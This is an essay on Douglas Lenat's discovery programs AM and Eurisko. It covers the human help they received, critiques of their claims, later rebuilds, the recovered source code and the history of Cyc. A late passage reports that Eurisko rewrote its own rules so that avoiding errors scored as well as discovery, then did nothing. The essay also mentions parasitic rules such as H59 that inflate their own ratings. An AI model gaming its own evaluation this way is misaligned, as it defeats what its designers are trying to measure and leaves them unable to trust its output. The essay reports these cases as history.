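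The thesis is more exact in places. It gives a threshold of 5 per cent for the rule that generalizes rarely satisfied tests, and an appendix shows some rules in Lisp. Lenat and Brown defend the rest by saying that the code for such terms was quite trivial, though they admit that turning large pieces of code into short English phrases left out many exceptional cases. But even trivial code can determine what a program finds, and they concede in the same article that AM's tests for similarity had mathematical knowledge built into them.

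Ritchie and Hanna also picked out obscure steps in the construction of new concepts, some of which Lenat had called "hacks". Programmers use the word for a quick fix to a particular difficulty, so it suggested that he had added special code to get AM to a result he wanted. Lenat agreed that the obscure steps were "at the heart of why and how AM worked", but said he had chosen the term badly. He said he had meant knowledge about writing programs in Interlisp, none of it specific to mathematics or to AM's behaviour. AM had begun as a thesis on automatic programming, under Cordell Green, and Lenat now described writing and testing tiny Lisp programs as a fundamental source of its power.

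If Lenat was right about the hacks, he had not rigged the results. But in 1982 he had not yet noticed how much mathematics his tests for similarity contained, so he could have overlooked mathematics in the hacks as well. Only the code could show whether he had, and Ritchie and Hanna did not have it. No one could rebuild AM faithfully from the English rules either. Lenat and Brown fully conceded this point, writing that "the code ought to have been provided". Lenat still did not publish it, and it remained out of public view until White_Flame found it in 2023.

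An editor had raised similar doubts with Lenat before. In *Your Paper on Heuristics*, a letter about a paper Lenat had submitted to the same journal, Daniel Bobrow (1981) complained that the paper read like a funding proposal. He asked how much of its main example was a "proposed scenario" and how much a running program had actually done. He also asked whether Lenat could really plot the paper's curves of usefulness for any of his heuristics, or whether the curves were only a metaphor. Bobrow said he could not tell, even though he knew Lenat's work reasonably well.

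### The kinds of help

Lenat's publications mention at least five kinds of human help:

| Help | AM | Eurisko |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the starting material | 115 concepts and about 243 rules | about 200 concepts for mathematics; 146 units and a first fleet for Traveller |
| Naming results | at least 13 new names in the listed run | recognising a class Eurisko had defined as Lisp atoms |
| Steering runs | possible, but not used in the published runs, according to Lenat | choosing a topic; moving the chip work to a different level of detail |
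| Tidying discoveries | faster procedures for three operations | rewriting most of the number theory concepts that Eurisko had found |
| Pruning rules | none reported during a run | about every 12 hours of machine time in the Traveller work |

Naming was the most visible help the user gave AM, but it probably had the least effect on what the program did. *Results* (1976), the thesis chapter with the step-by-step list, records the user supplying names such as "Doubling", "Squaring" and "Halving". AM had already found these operations, and nothing in the list suggests that a new name changed its next task. The names did affect readers, who saw a familiar operation where AM had only a label such as Self-Add. A name could also imply connections that AM had not made, as Haase objected in the case of "Numbers".

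Steering had surprisingly little effect on AM. A user could interrupt the program and change a concept's interest rating on a scale from 1 to 10. When someone rated sets above numbers, AM found only elementary facts, such as that the order in which one combines sets makes no difference, and did not reach infinite sets or any other advanced topic in set theory. The draft evaluation estimates that the best possible guidance made AM about three times as fast, and adds that even this comparison is unfair because the user knew where AM should go. This is good evidence that no one was leading AM to its results step by step. It also suggests that AM's starting rules and concepts limited it more than a lack of direction did.

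The choice of starting material deserves more weight. *Evaluating AM* names two ideas that were new to Lenat. One was the numbers with unusually many divisors. The other applies Goldbach's conjecture to angles. Any whole number of degrees from 0 to 180 is within one degree of the sum of two angles that each measure 0, 1 or a prime number of degrees up to 179. If the conjecture holds, the even numbers are exact sums, and every odd number is next to an even one. Lenat thought the conjecture useless and was unhappy to see AM trying it in geometry, so he had not planned this result. But AM had no geometry among its original concepts, and it could combine the two subjects only because Lenat had added geometry.

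The table omits two kinds of help given between runs. Lenat watched AM's behaviour and changed the program when he disliked what he saw. At one stage AM kept switching between two lines of work, such as primes and numbers with many divisors, whenever one became slightly less promising than the other. Most people found this unpalatable, so Lenat gave tasks an extra reason if they continued the current topic. AM also tended to repeat itself. It composed the operation Compose with itself, then composed the result with itself, and so on. Another rule stopped most of this. Because one rule kept AM on a topic and the other made it leave, someone had to find a workable balance. A later run could then be "totally unguided" and still benefit from what Lenat had learned from earlier bad runs.

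Lenat also chose which runs to publish. The list in *Results* omits some of the more boring tasks, as well as AM's very best discoveries, which came in runs that had gone in other directions. Readers of the thesis therefore see the highlights of several runs together. Lenat does not say how many runs there were or how many reached primes. He was frank about the quality of the program's judgment, though, and in the draft evaluation he counts two moments of insight and about twenty times as many of "stupid misdirection".

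Eurisko needed much more attention during its runs. For the Traveller work, someone selected Games as the current topic by pointing to it with a cursor, which gave it far greater weight than any other topic. Eurisko's own rules then led it to the task within that topic. It first defined the class of games that are not for two players, made a note to look into them later, and then turned to fleet battles.

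Lenat's pruning came after that. Over 1,300 hours of machine time, one review every 12 hours would make about 108 reviews, although there were fewer if he reviewed several machines' work each morning. Such reviews could make Eurisko look much better at inventing rules than it was:

```
Illustrative numbers: 10 new rules a night for 30 nights, 1 in 10 good

no pruning:                        30 good, 270 bad    10% good
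a person removes 80% of the bad:   30 good,  54 bad    36% good
```

In both cases the program wrote the same 30 good rules. But Eurisko used its rules to guide later designs and to make more rules, so each morning's pruning also affected the next night's work. Lenat also rewarded the rules he "understood and liked", which raised their chances of running again. The surviving rules therefore reflect Lenat's taste as well as Eurisko's output.

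### What the 60/40 estimate can mean

Lenat credited about 60 per cent of the Traveller win to himself and 40 per cent to Eurisko. He based this estimate on the pruning he describes just before it. This figure evidently leaves out the work of building Eurisko, since otherwise all of the program's share would go to the people who wrote it. It is unclear whether the estimate covers the 146 units and the first fleet.

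Lenat says that Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and design rules and recognised the significance of most of them. He says he recognised the significance of the rest, and sometimes noticed a faulty rule that Eurisko would have corrected only after wasting a great deal of time. His division of credit between himself and the program therefore cannot be based on original designs alone, since nearly all the credit would then go to Eurisko.

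Lenat also says that neither of them could have won alone. That fits poorly with an uneven split. One standard way to divide the credit for a joint result, the Shapley value, considers both orders in which the partners could have joined and averages what each one adds:

```
a = Lenat's chance of winning without Eurisko
b = Eurisko's chance of winning without Lenat
assume that together they are certain to win

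Lenat's share   = average of a and (1 - b) = (1 + a - b) / 2
Eurisko's share = average of b and (1 - a) = (1 + b - a) / 2
```

If neither partner could win alone, a and b are both zero and each gets half. Lenat's share reaches 60 per cent only if his chance of winning alone was 20 percentage points higher than Eurisko's. Lenat had never played the game. Six knockout rounds allow for 64 players, and in a full field an average entrant would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of winning.

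The estimate is probably an informal judgment about who did more of the work during the runs. It is still useful evidence because it counts against what Lenat was trying to show. His paper was about a program that makes discoveries, and he could have claimed more for it. But the estimate is not precise to two digits, and people who cite the win as Eurisko's achievement usually omit it.

Lenat suggests that the pruning mostly saved time, but that time could have affected the result because the tournament had a fixed date. If pruning made the search ten times as fast, the same work without it would have taken 13,000 hours, or about a year and a half on one machine running day and night, and the tournament would have been over long before. Even with unlimited time, Eurisko might not have corrected every fault. Its ordinary clean-up would not have removed H59, for example.

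Lenat had argued in his paper for cutting a program's "umbilicus", its dependence on people. Bobrow replied in his letter that human experts rarely work in such isolation, since they try out their ideas on colleagues, which suggests that complete independence should not be treated as the ideal. By that standard, a daily conversation with Lenat would not disqualify Eurisko as a discoverer. But no one knows what Eurisko could do alone, whereas readers can usually find this out about colleagues who publish together.

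### Dietterich's verdict

Dietterich (1987) wrote in *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an electronic newsletter on artificial intelligence, that more than ten years after AM nobody understood why it had worked. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, counted three explanations from Lenat. The thesis had credited the heuristics, and the article with Brown had credited the close match between Lisp and mathematics. A 1987 paper attributed the limits of both programs to their lack of everyday knowledge. No one had rigorously tested any of the three explanations.

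Dietterich called AM a success because it had shown interesting and novel behaviour, and a "methodological failure" because no one had followed it up with studies of why it succeeded and why it stopped. He added that AM was not unusual in this. Haase wrote in the same year that researchers in artificial intelligence usually dropped a project after it had received brief attention, and that Lenat's efforts to explain AM's problems were somewhat unusual. Lenat had done more than most to explain his program, but he relied largely on reflection on his own experience, and he changed his explanation without a test that ruled out the previous one.

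Dietterich's own hypothesis was that AM's ways of making concepts, such as composing or inverting operations, produced a space so full of interesting mathematics that almost any search would succeed. A search without heuristics would take more computation, but the extra amount would grow only moderately as the search went deeper. The Lisp notation would not matter either, because AM very rarely edited the code of a definition.

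The list in *Results* supports the last claim. AM edited the definition of equality to get "same size", but most of its later steps towards primes restricted, inverted or combined whole operations without changing the code inside them. Part of the disagreement, though, is over what counts as an operation on Lisp code. Lenat included composing two functions, and Dietterich apparently did not. They also agreed more than Dietterich suggested, since Lenat had written in 1983 that the density of useful concepts appeared crucial. Lenat thought this density depended on the notation as well as the operators, whereas Dietterich expected any notation to work.

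Dietterich's evidence came from Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, who had written a set of operators that, applied blindly, found addition, multiplication, square roots, exponentiation, logarithms and several other operations. This weakens the case that AM needed clever heuristics to reach arithmetic, but Dietterich's list of Shen's results does not include prime numbers, unique factorization or Goldbach's conjecture. Nor does the list show a program picking out the few concepts worth pursuing, which is what AM's heuristics were for. Shen also knew what AM had found when he chose the operators, so the same question about forethought applies to his program and Lenat's.

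Ritchie and Hanna's position is the best supported of these, because Lenat confirmed most of their specific complaints. It is also the most limited, since poor reporting does not show that AM had hidden help. The evidence favours Lenat's claim that AM chose its own tasks during a run. It gives much less support to the idea that AM was independent more broadly, because Lenat had selected its concepts, written its rules and adjusted both after watching it. The case for Eurisko's independence is weaker still, as Lenat's own figure of 40 per cent reflects.

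### Experiments that would have settled it

Removing AM's rules one at a time would have shown which ones its discoveries depended on. Lenat had made a start, since *Results* has a brief section on tampering with heuristics and Bobrow mentions results from pruning AM's rules. He could have run a full set of trials, though he would first have had to separate the rules that shared code. At about an hour per run, testing AM five times without each of its 243 rules would have taken about 1,215 hours, slightly less than Eurisko spent on the fleets.

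Removing rules one at a time can mislead when another rule can have the same effect. Lenat estimated that about two dozen heuristics contributed to each important discovery, so losing one might have made no difference. Testing every pair would have taken 29,403 runs, or more than three years of computing. Removing random groups of rules, say twenty at a time, would have taken less computing and could have shown how many AM could lose before it stopped reaching numbers or primes.

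Lenat found that random choice made AM at least a hundred times slower. This shows that guidance helped, but testing Dietterich's hypothesis required measuring how the slowdown grew with distance from the start. A researcher could have compared guided and unguided searches for concepts two, four, six and eight steps away. Slowdowns of 4, 16, 36 and 64 times would have supported his hypothesis. If they had been 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 times, the heuristics would have been essential for reaching anything far from the start.

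Lenat could easily have tested the effect of names by giving mathematicians AM's complete output, including the failures, with the machine's own labels, and asking them which concepts they recognised and which they thought worth studying. To test the effect of the starting material, he could have left the rules unchanged and had someone who did not know what he hoped to find choose the starting concepts for a new field.

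The Traveller work offered the best opportunity to separate Eurisko's contribution from Lenat's, because simulated battles could compare the results without a human judge. Three copies of Eurisko could have started with the same units and the same fleet and run for the same number of hours. Lenat would have pruned the first copy as usual and left the second alone. The third would have lost the same number of rules as the first each morning, chosen at random. A fourth search, using the simulator and random changes to the fleet but no heuristics, would have shown how much of the success came from simply fighting thousands of battles. If the unpruned copy's fleet had beaten the random search's and come close to the pruned copy's, there would have been a strong case for crediting Eurisko with the designs. If only the copy Lenat pruned had done well, he would have deserved more than the 60 per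 cent of the credit he gave himself.

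## Rebuilt versions and the recovered source code

Without Lenat's code, other researchers who wanted a working program for experiments had to rebuild AM and Eurisko from his descriptions. The best-documented attempt is Cyrano, which Ken Haase began at MIT in about 1985. In his 1986 report, Haase says the first version copied most of Eurisko's control structure and representation and "duplicated about half of AM's reported performance".

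Cyrano's results are the best outside evidence from the period that AM worked roughly as Lenat had described. The program started from operations on sets and arrived at numbers and several operations on them. But Haase does not say which half of AM's results he reproduced or how he counted them, and he reports no work on fleets or circuits. The other half may be missing because Lenat had described some rules too vaguely, or because Haase had not finished the work.

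Besides reading the papers, Haase had talked with Lenat several times and spent some hours using Eurisko at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. He is one of the few people outside Lenat's group known to have used the program.

### What Haase changed

The first Cyrano stored its concepts in records with slots, as Eurisko did. Haase then dropped the records and redesigned the program around a network of types, in which each type has links to broader types above it and narrower ones below. The program makes a new type by combining old ones. In Haase's notation, the odd perfect squares would look like this:

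```
(define odd-squares
  (type-intersection odd-numbers perfect-squares))
```

The software then inferred that the new type belonged below both odd numbers and perfect squares. Haase met his requirement of closure by giving every result the same form as the starting concepts.

If a program can also define a type as everything outside another type, working out which types contain which can take an impossibly long time. Haase therefore let Cyrano record that two types had no members in common, but not that together they included every possible member.

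Cyrano also turned every conjecture into a question about whether one class lies inside another. For the conjecture that doubling preserves divisibility, the first class contains pairs of doublings where one input divides the other, and the second contains pairs where one output divides the other. Doubling 3 and doubling 12 form a pair that belongs to both, because 3 divides 12 and 6 divides 24. If every pair in the first class is also in the second, the conjecture is true. The same conjecture about adding 1 is false, because 3 divides 12 but 4 does not divide 13. Cyrano generated examples until it found a counterexample or reached a set number of successes, so, like AM, it could support a conjecture but not prove it.

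Haase replaced CANONIZE with an operation that groups things by any relation, such as lists by their size. Operations on lists then carry over to the resulting classes. Joining a two-element list to a three-element list always gives a five-element list, so joining lists becomes addition. AM had needed a separate step to turn joining lists into addition.

Some relations define classes too broad to be useful. For example, the class of lists that differ from (A B C) includes nearly every list. Cyrano tried each relation on a random sample and discarded those whose classes covered too much of it.

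Haase also dropped the numerical task priorities used in AM and Eurisko. Cyrano worked through all the tasks in a related group, in order or at random, and was supposed to form better groups as it learned how the tasks turned out. Lenat's trials suggest that AM needed some ranking of its tasks, though a rough one was enough. Haase's design would work if choosing the right group mattered more than ranking the tasks within it, but he reports no comparison of the two methods.

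By 1987 Haase had not yet got Cyrano to reach fractions or the arithmetic of remainders, though he still expected it to. He also wrote that the program had not advanced far enough to show how to choose among the many groupings it could form. Cyrano was a clearer theory of how a program can make usable concepts, but it left open how the program should pick the good ones. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, supervised Haase's subsequent doctoral thesis, *Invention and exploration in discovery* (Haase, 1990).

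Paraprogramming Dispatches' *Some documents on AM and EURISKO* mentions Pythagoras, a simple imitation of AM in a textbook by Steven Tanimoto. A teaching version can show how an agenda and a few rules work together, but it cannot test whether Lenat's 243 rules did what he reported.

### A program that learns what is interesting

*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) addresses the choice of concepts. It introduces FERMAT, an environment in which a program develops mathematics step by step. Nine rules make new definitions from old ones. One of them, Match, sets two inputs equal, much like Lenat's f(x, x) rule. Four more rules make conjectures, which a theorem prover tries to settle. AM could only test its conjectures on examples, although the paper credits it with proving them.

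FERMAT's rules are a generalization of those in HR, a discovery program that Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh described in 2000. HR's designers had written its measures of interest by hand, as Lenat had for AM. Tsoukalas and colleagues instead had a language model write them:

1. The model writes a short Python program that gives each concept a score.
2. FERMAT uses the scores to decide what to develop next.
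3. The researchers count how many items on a list of known mathematics it reaches.
4. The model gets the best scoring programs and writes new ones based on them.

They repeated this for 64 rounds. The number theory list had 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory book. A second list had 67 items about a finite field, a number system with 27 elements. In a version of the method called EvoAbstract, a language model also picked out useful pieces of the best programs every eight rounds and saved them in a library for later programs.

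The table gives the average number of listed items that FERMAT reached in a 60-second run:

| How FERMAT chose concepts | Starting from zero, successor and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Best hand-written measure | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Best of 64 single attempts by GPT-4o | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| Evolved programs, no library | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
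| Evolved programs with library (EvoAbstract) | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

The best hand-written measure preferred concepts that had taken few steps to make. The evolved programs beat it in all three settings, by a wide margin in two of them. Their figures come from the best program in each run and so overstate typical performance, but the GPT-4o figures also come from the best of many attempts and are much lower. The benefit of the library is doubtful. The programs evolved with it scored higher only in basic arithmetic, by 1.57 items, and their four runs there had a standard deviation of 10.5.

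These results bear on Dietterich's suggestion that almost any search would succeed with AM's ways of making concepts, though a blind search would need more computing. Starting from basic arithmetic, random choice reached less than a fifth as many listed items as EvoAbstract did, so guidance clearly helped. But every run had the same 60 seconds, and FERMAT's rules are not AM's. A fair test would require running the random search longer to see whether it caught up.

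With evolved measures, FERMAT got from zero and the successor function to addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors. Starting from basic arithmetic, it reached powers and primes. It had trouble going further because by the time it defined primes, it had so many other concepts that useful steps involving primes were hard to find among them. AM, by contrast, made its best-known conjectures after it reached primes. FERMAT also rated equality too highly and produced many empty statements about it.

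In the finite field, adding three copies of any element gives zero. FERMAT defined this operation but did not conjecture that the result is always zero. One of the slots Eurisko had invented for heuristics was for checking whether a new function always gives the same result.

Counting items on a list gives FERMAT the clear measure of success that AM lacked. It also protects the scoring from rules like H59, because a scoring program can't improve its result by rating its own concepts highly. However, the count includes only concepts already in the book. A new concept as good as AM's numbers with unusually many divisors would not count unless someone had already listed it. The method learns which concepts to develop but cannot invent new ways of making them, which Tsoukalas and colleagues name as an open problem.

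A list of human judgments might be less restrictive than a list of textbook results. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) studies what mathematicians find interesting so that discovery programs can select their output accordingly.

### How the code came to light

Lenat became much more guarded about his programs over time. His thesis names AM's files on a Stanford computer and adds, "So if you want to steal AM, take all four files!" But he was secretive about Eurisko, and he later said he had no copy of either program.

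On 24 November 2023, less than three months after Lenat's death, White_Flame was discussing this change of attitude with another enthusiast online. "AM" is too common to be a useful search term, but the thesis also names the files TOP6, CON6 and UTIL6. White_Flame searched for those names and found them in SAILDART, Bruce Baumgart's archive of old files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. Lenat's account, under his initials DBL, contained AM, Eurisko and files about Traveller.

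Earlier searches had found nothing because a password protected the account during Lenat's lifetime. The discovery does not show that Lenat's statement was false, since the files were in an archive maintained by someone else, and he may have had no copy of his own or forgotten what he had left at Stanford.

AM had also survived on paper. *AM coding in Interlisp* (Lenat, 1975) is a printout of the program from that December, among the papers of the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum. Its accession number suggests that the university's archives received it in 1986. White_Flame mentions another set of documents, collected by Herbert Stoyan, that includes parts of AM but apparently not Eurisko. Researchers can compare several versions of AM, which is useful because Lenat was changing it daily while he wrote the thesis. For Eurisko, they seem to have only the files from Lenat's account.

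### What survives and what runs

The AM files date from about 1977. In the notes to *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, white-flame writes that they do not quite match the thesis. Someone had split TOP6 into two files, TA and TB. The copy of CON6 is much newer than the other files, and AM may need an older copy from the archive to work. If CON6 holds the concepts, as its name suggests, the difference matters because losing even one starting concept could keep AM from reaching numbers.

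AM ran on a PDP-10, a large computer with 256k words of main memory. Interlisp took up 140k, leaving 116k for AM's data, though compiled code could go in a separate space. This fits Lenat's complaints about lack of space. Neither White_Flame's account nor the notes to the collection report that anyone has run the recovered AM.

Eurisko does run. A programmer known as seveno4 got it working in early 2024 on Medley Interlisp, a revived version of the Lisp system from Xerox's computers, "with almost no changes". The instructions that seveno4 published with Lenat's code come down to four commands:

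```
(TCOMPL 'EUR)       compile the file EUR
(LOAD 'EUR.LCOM)    load the compiled program
(Snazzy)            turn on the graphical display
(Eurisko)           start
```

The last command also accepts a number from 0 to 100 that sets how much Eurisko prints about its work. The program needed few changes despite its age, which suggests that the recovered files are nearly complete. White_Flame thought so before anyone had run them, even though the code was dense and had few comments.

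Researchers can also run the program and compare its behavior with the log of March 1981. If the recovered program had the same rules and also tended to get stuck on variants of H1, this would confirm that the log shows the program's ordinary behavior.

The Traveller work is harder to recover. Its files are mixed in with the rest of Eurisko's, and White_Flame did not establish how complete they are. Lenat also ran Eurisko on Xerox machines, where it added rules over months of use. That working copy is probably lost, along with most of what the program had learned. Even with a complete set of starting units, someone could therefore only restart the fleet design, with different random choices and without Lenat's pruning.

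### Testing the published claims

*Executable Archaeology* (March 2026) describes reviving the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic. The researchers built an interpreter for the program's obsolete language and ran code from a 1963 report, changing less than 1 per cent of it. A second study with the same title (November 2026) adds the original 1956 code. It argues that running the original shows whether the published code worked as its creators described and lets researchers experiment on it, while rewriting the program in a modern language shows only that its method can be expressed in that language.

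By this distinction, Cyrano tested Lenat's ideas, while the version of Eurisko on Medley can be used to test his program. As of December 2026, no study appears to have checked his published claims against the code of AM or Eurisko. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) discusses both programs but relies on Lenat's publications, accepting his accounts of the parasitic heuristics and of the help AM got from Lisp. It concludes that an observer's impression of novelty is not enough, and that researchers should remove parts of a discovery program and measure what it can no longer do.

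A careful reading of the files alone can settle some of the old disputes about AM. The code should show how many separate rules there were, what number the program used for a phrase such as "frequently used", and whether the steps Lenat called "hacks" contained any mathematics. A reader would still have to decide which version of the files matches the runs in the thesis.

Removing rules one at a time requires a working AM, but the tests would no longer take long. If a modern computer ran AM a thousand times as fast as the PDP-10 did, testing AM five times without each of its rules would take about 73 minutes instead of 1,215 hours, and testing it once without each pair of rules would take a little over 29 hours instead of 29,403.

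The extra speed would cause a problem, because AM measured effort in seconds. One rule waits until AM has spent at least ten seconds looking for examples. In Lenat's illustration, AM had tried 244 pairs of lists before this rule applied. At a thousand times the speed, it would try about 244,000. Tasks would also hit their memory limits long before their time limits, and AM would have far more examples to base its conjectures on. Anyone repeating the old runs would have to slow AM's clock to match.

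More memory, however, would allow a new experiment. AM's runs had ended when the computer ran out of memory, and by then the hit rate was already low. With the clock corrected and a hundred times the memory, the program could continue for what would have been days on the PDP-10. If it never recovered, that would support Lenat's view that AM needed new heuristics or a better notation. If it eventually found another productive subject, as it had when it moved from sets to numbers, then at least part of the decline was an unproductive stretch that the PDP-10 had too little memory to get past.

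## Why Lenat turned to Cyc

In 1984 Lenat joined the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, and began Cyc, a project to write down by hand what everybody knows about the everyday world. He chose this over giving Eurisko a bigger computer or another new notation. He expected Cyc to take ten years, after which he thought programs could go back to making discoveries, this time without running out of new ones.

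### From exhausted rules to missing knowledge

Lenat's reasoning starts with AM's falling hit rate. The blogger Yuxi Liu reconstructs the argument in *Cyc*, a long obituary for the project published in 2025. About two dozen heuristics contributed to each of AM's discoveries, and each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries. So the number of discoveries must roughly equal the number of heuristics, and AM's 243 heuristics did produce nearly 200 new concepts.

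This tally describes what happened in AM's runs, but it doesn't show that heuristics wear out. A general rule such as f(x, x) could still contribute to a twenty-fifth discovery, and Lenat's first explanation was that AM's concepts had moved beyond what its rules about sets could handle.

Eurisko could write new heuristics, but according to Liu the rules that wrote them also stopped producing much after a dozen or so uses. Liu illustrates the problem with round numbers:

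```
100 heuristics                   -> 1,000 discoveries
100 rules for making heuristics  -> 1,000 heuristics -> 10,000 discoveries
```

Another level of rules would multiply the total by ten again and still leave a limit, which only a person could raise.

The evidence for this second step is much weaker than for AM. Lenat published no record of how Eurisko's output changed over time, and his 1983 paper describes the program as having finally begun to work. Liu also quotes a later recollection in which Eurisko stopped for a different reason. Lenat would often find it "dead" in the morning because it had changed its own rules so that avoiding errors counted as much as making discoveries, and it could avoid every error by doing nothing. He fixed this with a heuristic that Eurisko could not modify, and it is hard to see how everyday knowledge would have helped.

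Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, wrote that decades of work on machine learning, automatic programming and language understanding, including the work on AM and Eurisko, had convinced them that none of these would scale up without a large base of real-world knowledge. Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, argued that people do most of their learning at the fringe of what they already know, so the more they know, the faster they learn. A program that knows very little therefore learns very slowly. He estimated that Eurisko knew about ten thousand things and a six-year-old about a billion.

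### Analogy as the way to keep going

Lenat thought people rarely get stuck as his programs did because they can borrow ideas from distant fields. A doctor who has run out of medical ideas might think of the disease as an enemy army and try to contain it. The supply of such comparisons grows much faster than the supply of facts. Lenat, in *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, a talk from about 1987, pointed out that nine things allow only 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs, so the chance of a new and useful analogy among them is negligible. The same formula gives very different results for larger stores:

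| Things known | Possible pairs |
|---|---|
| 9 | 36 |
| 10,000 (Eurisko) | about 50 million |
| 500,000 (Lenat's figure in the talk for what every child knows) | about 125 billion |

Most of these pairs are worthless. Lenat's example is that juries and doughnuts both come by the dozen. Combining operations had raised the same problem, and he proposed the same remedy. He planned to classify analogies along four dimensions and write separate heuristics for each of the thousand or more resulting types. But these heuristics would also be finite and handwritten, so the argument from exhaustion applies to them too unless the program can add to them itself.

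Lenat and colleagues describe how Cyc would extend an analogy. Suppose it has recorded that bacteria correspond to enemy soldiers and drugs to weapons. Bacteria have a slot called susceptibleToDrugs, but enemy soldiers have no corresponding slot, so Cyc proposes a new one, susceptibleToWeapons. To determine what can have the new slot, it looks up what can have susceptibleToDrugs, finds bacteria, and uses the analogy to replace bacteria with enemy soldiers.

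The early results concerned data entry. In the talk, Lenat says that his group took about four hours to diagram the medical professions, then nine minutes to diagram the educational ones by copying each medical concept and editing it, for instance changing patients to students. People already knew everything they were entering, so this does not show that a program could use analogies to find something new.

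### Expert systems and money

Lenat had a second reason for wanting to give computers common sense, unrelated to the slowdown of AM and Eurisko. Expert systems worked well within a narrow field but failed absurdly outside it. MYCIN could identify which of five kinds of meningitis a patient probably had, but Lenat joked that it would also diagnose a broken bicycle with one of them.

The 1985 article works through a less comic failure. A medical system contains the rule that if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have X?" and the patient says yes, then the patient has X. The rule fails when the patient lies, so someone adds an exception, and later another. Lenat and colleagues wanted Cyc to supply the exceptions:

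1. The person entering the rule tells Cyc that asking a question in an interview is a kind of querying.
2. Cyc finds that querying involves communicating and remembering.
3. It collects the conditions attached to these general concepts, such as that the listener understands the message and the speaker wants to convey it.
4. It reverses each condition to get a way in which the rule can fail.

This gives six exceptions in their example, none of which is medical knowledge. Three concern the patient, who may have misunderstood the question, misremembered the answer or not wanted the doctor to know it. The other three concern the doctor.

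Money also mattered. Lenat and colleagues list a decade of funding among the things that made the project possible, and Liu attributes the funding to American alarm over Japan's computing programme. No university group could have paid for a project this size. There is less evidence that Lenat expected Cyc to help his career. He gave up a professorship at Stanford, and in 1989 he joked that he would be "rehabilitated" as a learning researcher in the second half of the 1990s.

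### The plan and a sample entry

The group started with a one-volume desk encyclopedia but was mostly interested in what its writers had left out. Lenat's stock example was a pair of sentences: Napoleon died on St Helena, and Wellington was saddened. Any reader can tell that Wellington outlived Napoleon. To infer this, a program needs to know that people live for a single stretch of time, and that they must be alive and aware of an event to be saddened by it.

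The first article the group encoded was about coke, the fuel. It mentions extracting metal from ore in a blast furnace, which led to this entry:

```
Smelting
  elementOf:             IndustrialProcesses
  inputs:                MetalOre, Coke
  locus:                 BlastFurnaces
  applicationOfProcess:  ReductionOfMetalOxide
```

The entry uses Eurisko's format, and the language was similar to RLL-1. An earlier version of the entry also described heating the ore and what was left afterwards. The group moved those facts to more general records, from which Smelting inherits them. They then wrote down facts the article took for granted, for example that a process usually consumes its fuel and that people run industrial processes because the products are worth more than the materials.

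They planned to do this for about 400 articles, one of each type they could distinguish. Between 10 and 50 less specialised workers would then add the remaining 30,000 or so by copying the nearest existing entry and editing it. At one paragraph per person per day, Lenat and his colleagues estimated that this would take about 150 person-years, which assumes 200 working days a year. In the talk, Lenat gave a figure of 250 person-years for the decade's work.

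In 1989 Cyc had half a million entries, and Lenat expected it to have 5 million by the middle of 1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994. It would then reach what he called the crossover, after which it would be cheaper to let Cyc learn mostly by itself and from online texts. His tongue-in-cheek answer to the title of his article was "September 1, 1994".

Lenat ended his talk by saying that once the common-sense work had succeeded, there would be time to return to learning and discovery. The 1985 article suggests running Cyc overnight, as Lenat had run Eurisko, to look for interesting analogies, and it lists "autonomous design-discovery engines" among the eventual products.

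### How Cyc turned out

The crossover did not come in 1994. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported about a million handwritten axioms and 100,000 concepts after a person-century of work. The axiom count was a fiftieth of the number of entries he had forecast, although a 1989 entry and a 1995 axiom were not the same unit.

The group also had to replace Cyc's slot notation with a form of mathematical logic. Slots work well for facts about two things, such as a process and its inputs, but they are awkward for facts about three, such as that Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio, and for beliefs about other people's wishes. The group also dropped most of Cyc's numerical ratings of certainty, because dozens of people were inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules and nobody could keep them consistent. Instead, Cyc treated each statement as true by default within a stated context and compared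 arguments for and against a conclusion.

Lenat kept moving the date. The 2001 forecast below comes from press interviews that Liu collected, and the 2016 statement comes from MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*.

| Year | What Lenat expected or said |
|---|---|
| 1985 | the whole desk encyclopedia encoded by about 1993 |
| 1989 | learning mostly without help from late 1994 |
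| 1995 | very high hopes for machine learning and language understanding within ten years |
| 2001 | as much knowledge as a typical person by 2007 and as much as humanity by 2011, then experiments of its own |
| 2016 | Cyc essentially done, with mostly specialist knowledge left to add |

By Liu's account Cyc eventually contained about 30 million assertions, which had taken some 2,000 person-years and $200 million. These totals allow a rough test of Lenat's claim that the more a system knows, the faster it learns:

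```
up to 1995:   1 million assertions /   100 person-years = 10,000 per person-year
after 1995:  29 million assertions / 1,900 person-years = about 15,300 per person-year
```

An increase of about half over almost thirty years is far short of the takeoff he had predicted. The average may hide a late improvement, because Liu estimates that the cost of an assertion fell about sevenfold after 2015. But Cyc was then adding specialised knowledge for paying customers, and Liu suggests that business rules already written down are simply easier to encode.

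Liu found no evidence that Cyc had begun to educate itself or to show general intelligence. Cyc did find users. In 2016 a company called Lucid was working with the Cleveland Clinic so that doctors could search for suitable patients for clinical studies in ordinary English and see the reasoning behind each choice. Liu judges that the known commercial uses needed only standard methods from expert systems and databases. This judgment rests on an incomplete record, because the company behind Cyc published little and removed much of what it had published. However, the company would have had good reason to show a self-educating machine if it had one.

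### Lenat's defence

In 1995 Lenat argued that counting axioms was misleading. Cyc included about a thousand occupations. It could have stored a million rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons", but it expressed the same knowledge with one general rule that occupations rarely overlap, plus a thousand rules that each placed one occupation under a broader one. A good knowledge base might therefore grow slowly. This is a fair objection to comparing totals, though Lenat had used totals to set the date of the crossover.

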